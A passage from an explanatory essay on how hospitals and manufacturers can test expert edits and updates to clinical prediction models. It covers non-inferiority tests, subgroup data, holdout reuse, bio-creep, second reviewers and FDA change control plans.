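In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) built a testing procedure on this fact and replayed it on 785 pairs of old and updated models. For harmless updates that changed more than 1% of outputs, the procedure needed a median of 327 known answers to reach a verdict, compared with 2,906 when it sampled cases without regard to disagreement. It flagged 98.6% of the updates that lowered accuracy by two points or more, and in the main experiment it never flagged a harmless one.

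Some edits can be checked without known answers. An edit that changes 0.4% of decisions cannot lower overall accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. But this limit applies only to overall accuracy. If the changed decisions all concern patients over 100, the edit could make all of those decisions wrong.

### Failing to find harm

Before testing the triage edit, a team can choose the largest loss it will accept, such as half a point, and then release the edit only if the data rule out a larger loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It is safer than releasing the edit whenever a test finds no significant loss, because a small test, such as one on 1,000 cases, is likely to find none even when the edit is harmful.

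The triage edit's true loss is one point. With 1,000 cases and a tolerance of half a point, a team will release the edit about 83% of the time if its rule is to release unless it detects a loss beyond the tolerance, and about 1% of the time if it requires non-inferiority.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, found a larger gap in a simulation with 32 subgroups of 512 cases each. The update helped 31 subgroups and harmed one slightly more than the tolerance allowed. The rule that tested for harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The first figure is high partly because the program required stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup to avoid false alarms across 32 tests.

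The stricter rule blocks many harmless edits. An edit that makes 2.5% of decisions better and 2.5% worse would pass the half-point test on 1,000 cases only about 17% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% takes about 12,400 cases, of which about 620 would need known answers. With a tolerance of one point, about 3,100 cases would be enough. The tolerance should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong decision does, and the team has to set it before seeing the results.

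### Subgroups and scarce data

If a subgroup makes up 5% of patients, a test on 3,900 cases includes about 195 of its members, and the triage edit would change about 10 of their decisions. Even if eight changed for the worse and two for the better, a loss of about three percentage points, the result would not be significant (p = 0.11). To get 3,900 members of the subgroup by ordinary sampling, the hospital would need 78,000 patients. The hospital would do better to collect extra cases from the subgroups that the edit is most likely to affect.

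If an edit must pass in every subgroup, testing more subgroups does not require a stricter threshold for each one, because an edit that harms a subgroup must still pass that subgroup's test. But safe edits fail more often as subgroups are added. If a safe edit has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight independent subgroups, it passes in all eight only 43% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few cases, even when the new model was more accurate on average.

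A team with little data has several options:

- It can run the edited version silently on new patients, without showing anyone the output, and look up answers only where the two versions disagree. At 100 patients a week, 3,900 cases take nine months, but the team needs only about 200 answers.
- It can pool cases with other hospitals, though their patients and coding may differ.
- It can make a smaller edit. Moving a risk curve half as far usually changes fewer decisions, which limits the damage if the editor is wrong.
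- It can use the same cases both to choose an edit and to judge it, with the method that Sunaryono tested.

Sunaryono's method, called cross-fitting, divides the cases into three parts. A program chooses the best update on two parts and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. The method was compared, using past data from 12 clinical tasks, with a simple rule that accepted any update with a better validation score. Of the updates the simple rule accepted, 20% brought no improvement on separate data. With cross-fitting and the stricter threshold, the figure was zero.

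This method suits a program better than a person, because a physician who notices a strange curve in one part of the data can't forget it before looking at the next. Three physicians could each work on a different two thirds of the data, but nobody seems to have tried this with expert edits.

Sunaryono also found that, across five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a validation gain of half a point or less brought no gain on new data or made results worse. For validation gains above two points, the figure was at most 4%. A team that cannot collect more data should keep the old version when the only argument for an edit is a small gain.

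### Corrections, staged release and a way back

If people will correct the model's concepts in use, the team should test both the original and edited models with and without corrections. In the robot experiment, the wrong sign constraint made the model more accurate until people corrected its concepts. The corrections should come from people like those who will use the model, since simulated experts who never err can make an edit look better than it will be in practice.

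The edited version can then run silently on live data, which may expose an outdated drug code that was still valid in the test data. After that, one ward can use it before the whole hospital does. Counting how often an alert fires can reveal a sudden failure, as in Oregon.

A model's accuracy is harder to measure after release because its output changes what happens to patients. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses this problem for a blood test that predicts cancer. Doctors act on the result, so they may never learn what would have happened without it. Similarly, if doctors send patients with asthma to intensive care because an edited pneumonia model rates them as high risk, and the patients survive, later records will make those risk estimates look like false alarms.

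The team also needs an exact copy of the old version and a rule, written in advance, for when to return to it. At the Brigham, researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what an alert had looked like before someone changed it. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose, a failed test ends the attempt and the old model stays in use. A revised edit then needs new test data or a testing plan that allowed from the start for another attempt.

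The old version is not always safe, however. If the team made the edit because the original model might send patients with asthma home, restoring that model brings the danger back. The team should instead stop using the model for those patients and let physicians decide.

### Using the same test data again

Editors will naturally adjust a failed edit and run the test again, but they learn something about the test cases from every result, including the first failure. Eventually the edit may fit the peculiarities of those cases, even if the editors never see a record.

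Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 features and a random label, so any model's true accuracy would be 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest in a simple model. That model scored over 63% on the test cases.

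Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test data:

1. The analyst submits a model.
2. The program compares the model's training score with its test score.
3. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score, which the analyst already knows.
4. If they are far apart, the program returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
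5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so the analyst learns very little about the test cases. In the experiment with random labels, the reusable holdout prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 features were related to the label, the analyst still found a good model.

It would not help much with the triage edit. In the experiments, "close" meant within about four percentage points, while the triage edit causes a loss of only one. By the theorem's formula, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within five points of the truth would take about 5.5 million test cases, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theoretical settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 test cases and less noise. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that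 the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of test cases.

A simpler way to protect the test data is to tell the editor only whether each edit passed. Suppose an editor tests five edits in sequence, basing each on the earlier results. With only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible versions of the second edit, four of the third, and 31 possible edits in all. If the team tests each edit at the 0.16% level (5% divided by 31), the chance of approving any bad edit stays below 5%. If the team instead reported scores with 100 possible values, there could be 100 million versions of the fifth edit alone. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) uses this idea to develop tests for small samples. These tests can be less strict than dividing 5% by the number of possible edits, because successive versions of a model tend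 to resemble each other.

The disadvantage is that "fail" doesn't show the editor what to repair. To find that out, they need the development set, which they can look at as often as they like.

### A series of small losses

With a tolerance of half a point per edit, ten edits could make the model nearly five points worse, even if every test gave the right verdict. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

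Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the approval of new versions of medical software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version had to improve one of the two and could lower the other by up to five points. In one simulation the manufacturer's proposals gradually got worse, each lowering one measure by 2.5 points and raising the other by 1.25. Two such changes in opposite directions lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation the proposals improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

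The table shows the average sensitivity of the final model. Specificity was almost the same.

| What a new version had to be compared with | Proposals that got worse | Proposals that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No changes allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each version only with the latest one allowed the decline. Comparing each version only with the first prevented the decline, but in the other simulation it let later versions lose about half of the improvement earlier versions had made. Comparing each version with every approved version did well in both simulations. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds of proposals, by making each test stricter when there were many tests.

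This protection slows down good changes. When every proposal was a large improvement, a related policy that relaxes its tests after a clear improvement had an average sensitivity of 75.7% over the whole run, compared with 77.1% for the policy that looked only at the latest version. The protection also failed when the patient population kept changing in ways that altered which model was better. Average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no changes at all. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that remain reliable under such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic tests in between, but they did not test this.

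Balachandran divides one error budget among an unlimited series of updates, so that the chance of any false verdict stays below the total. If the total is 5% and each update's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, the first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. But a loss smaller than the tolerance passes correctly, so a team still has to compare each new version with earlier ones to stop small losses from adding up.

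### When the data contain the fault

The most serious objection to all these tests is that experts often edit a model because they think the records are misleading. If a physician removes the effect of early care for asthma from the pneumonia model, the model will be less accurate on the same hospital's records. An approval rule that requires equal accuracy on those records would reject the edit and keep a dangerous model.

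Such edits should still be tested, because if they were exempt, any editor whose edit failed could claim that the data are wrong. To help guard against this, the physician can predict in writing that the loss will appear only among patients with asthma and that most of them received early care. If the test also shows losses elsewhere, the explanation is incomplete and the edit should fail. If the losses appear only where the physician predicted, the test is inconclusive and the team needs another kind of evidence.

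Data from another hospital or period are the easiest to obtain. They work well when the fault is local, such as an unusual way of coding a measurement. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, for example, removing disputed rules helped only on recoded data and later patients. But other hospitals' records would probably contain the same asthma pattern, because those hospitals also treat asthma patients early.

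Causal evidence concerns why the pattern exists. An invented example shows how data on treatment can reverse a conclusion:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 6.5% died |
| No asthma | 4 of 100 died (4%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 11.2% died |

Patients with asthma died less often overall, but more often than other patients given the same care. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that outcome data alone cannot resolve such a reversal. Resolving it also requires information about how the groups differ, and an assumption that this information leaves out nothing important. That assumption may fail here, since doctors usually send patients without asthma to intensive care because they are very ill. More of those patients would then die than the table shows, and asthma could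 look protective even among patients given the same care. The comparison therefore has to account for how ill patients were when they arrived.

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because it measures what happens to patients when doctors use each version, but it can require many patients. Suppose the edit changes 5% of decisions and lowers the death rate among those patients from 20% to 10%. If overall mortality is 10%, it falls by only half a point, and a trial of all patients would need about 55,000 in each group. A trial that randomizes only the patients on whom the versions disagree would need about 200 in each group, which means screening about 8,000. None of the edited models in the earlier sections has gone through such a trial. A trial would be unethical if physicians already had good reason to believe that one version would lead doctors to send patients home to die.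 It is appropriate when they are uncertain, for example about whether the jump in risk at age 86 was an artifact.

Consulting independent experts is faster and cheaper than running a trial. They can judge whether the physician's explanation is plausible, but their agreement adds little if they and the physician learned it from the same textbook. Of the four replies, only data from another source has much direct support from tests of expert edits. A reasonable policy would require such data when the suspected fault is local, and causal evidence or a trial when every hospital probably has the same fault. If waiting could endanger patients, the team can suspend the disputed part of the model in the meantime.

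### A second reviewer

Someone other than the editor should also approve each edit. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed edits are wrong, and a reviewer judges 80% of edits correctly. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the editors', 4 wrong edits and 64 good ones pass, so the share of wrong edits falls from 20% to 6%. The reviewer also rejects 16 good edits. If instead half of the wrong edits come from a belief that the reviewer shares, those 10 all pass, along with 2 of the others, and the share of wrong edits falls only from 20% to 16%.

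Blind review makes the reviewer's judgment more independent. The reviewer sees the cases on which the versions disagree, with the two outputs in random order, and judges them before learning which output came from the edit or the editor's reasons for the edit. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, as in the experiments with word estimates. The nearest thing to a test of blind review is the same study by Gennatas and colleagues, in which clinicians exposed faults in the data by rating patients' risk without seeing how many had died. But the clinicians were reviewing rules a program had learned, not a colleague's edits.

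Blinding does not help when both people already hold the same mistaken belief. A second cardiologist who also thought only of tablets would not have helped the hospitals that forgot about beta-blocker eye drops, but a pharmacist might have noticed the omission. It is therefore better to choose a reviewer with different training, or someone who knows how staff record the data.

*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually thorough review process for alert rules at Lille University Medical Center in France. Pharmacists proposed the rules, which then went to the whole clinical pharmacy team and to a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists. Over 22 months, pharmacists still judged 56.0% of critical alerts and 75.8% of noncritical ones irrelevant.

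These figures do not show that the review failed, because there was no comparison with unreviewed rules. The most common cause was poor performance of the software, including late or missing data, which a committee could not fix by reviewing rules. Some of the irrelevant alerts came from rules that did not suit a particular ward. The rule that produced the most noncritical alerts recommended replacing the blood thinner enoxaparin with another, tinzaparin. Surgical wards always refused the change because they reassessed patients' need for such drugs so often. The committee could have learned this beforehand from a surgeon, a surgical nurse or a short trial on one surgical ward.

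### What FDA recommends

Medical device manufacturers in the United States need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets them get this permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency issued the current version in August 2025.

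A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how it will develop and test them, including the criteria a change must meet. The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without submitting another application. The 2024 text covers both manual and automatic changes. It recommends test data that are independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from different sites, which addresses faults local to one site's records.

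These recommendations match several of the steps above, especially the written prediction and the test on unseen data. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

The approach suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining a model every year and running a fixed test. It suits an expert's edit less well. A physician who concludes next year that a curve reflects early treatment could not have described the resulting edit in this year's plan. If the edit could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer would generally have to apply again. This lets outsiders question the physician's belief, but it delays the repair if the physician is right.

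*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) compares these plans with the European Union's AI Act. Both emphasize continuous monitoring of a model's predictions, and before approval, manufacturers should describe the measures and patient groups they will use. The FDA has also issued draft guidance that proposes extending change control plans to medical devices in general.

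A newer question is who may judge a change. Some developers now use a language model to score versions of a medical system and keep the highest-scoring one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and test data that developers cannot see, but sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a language model selected, and acknowledges that the feasibility and benefits of this requirement still need testing. The same reasoning applies to a human expert who both proposes an edit and supplies the answers for testing it.

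Change control plans apply to devices that manufacturers submit to FDA. A hospital that rewrites one of its own alert rules usually doesn't submit it to FDA, so the hospital has to set its own tests and decide who can reject an edit.
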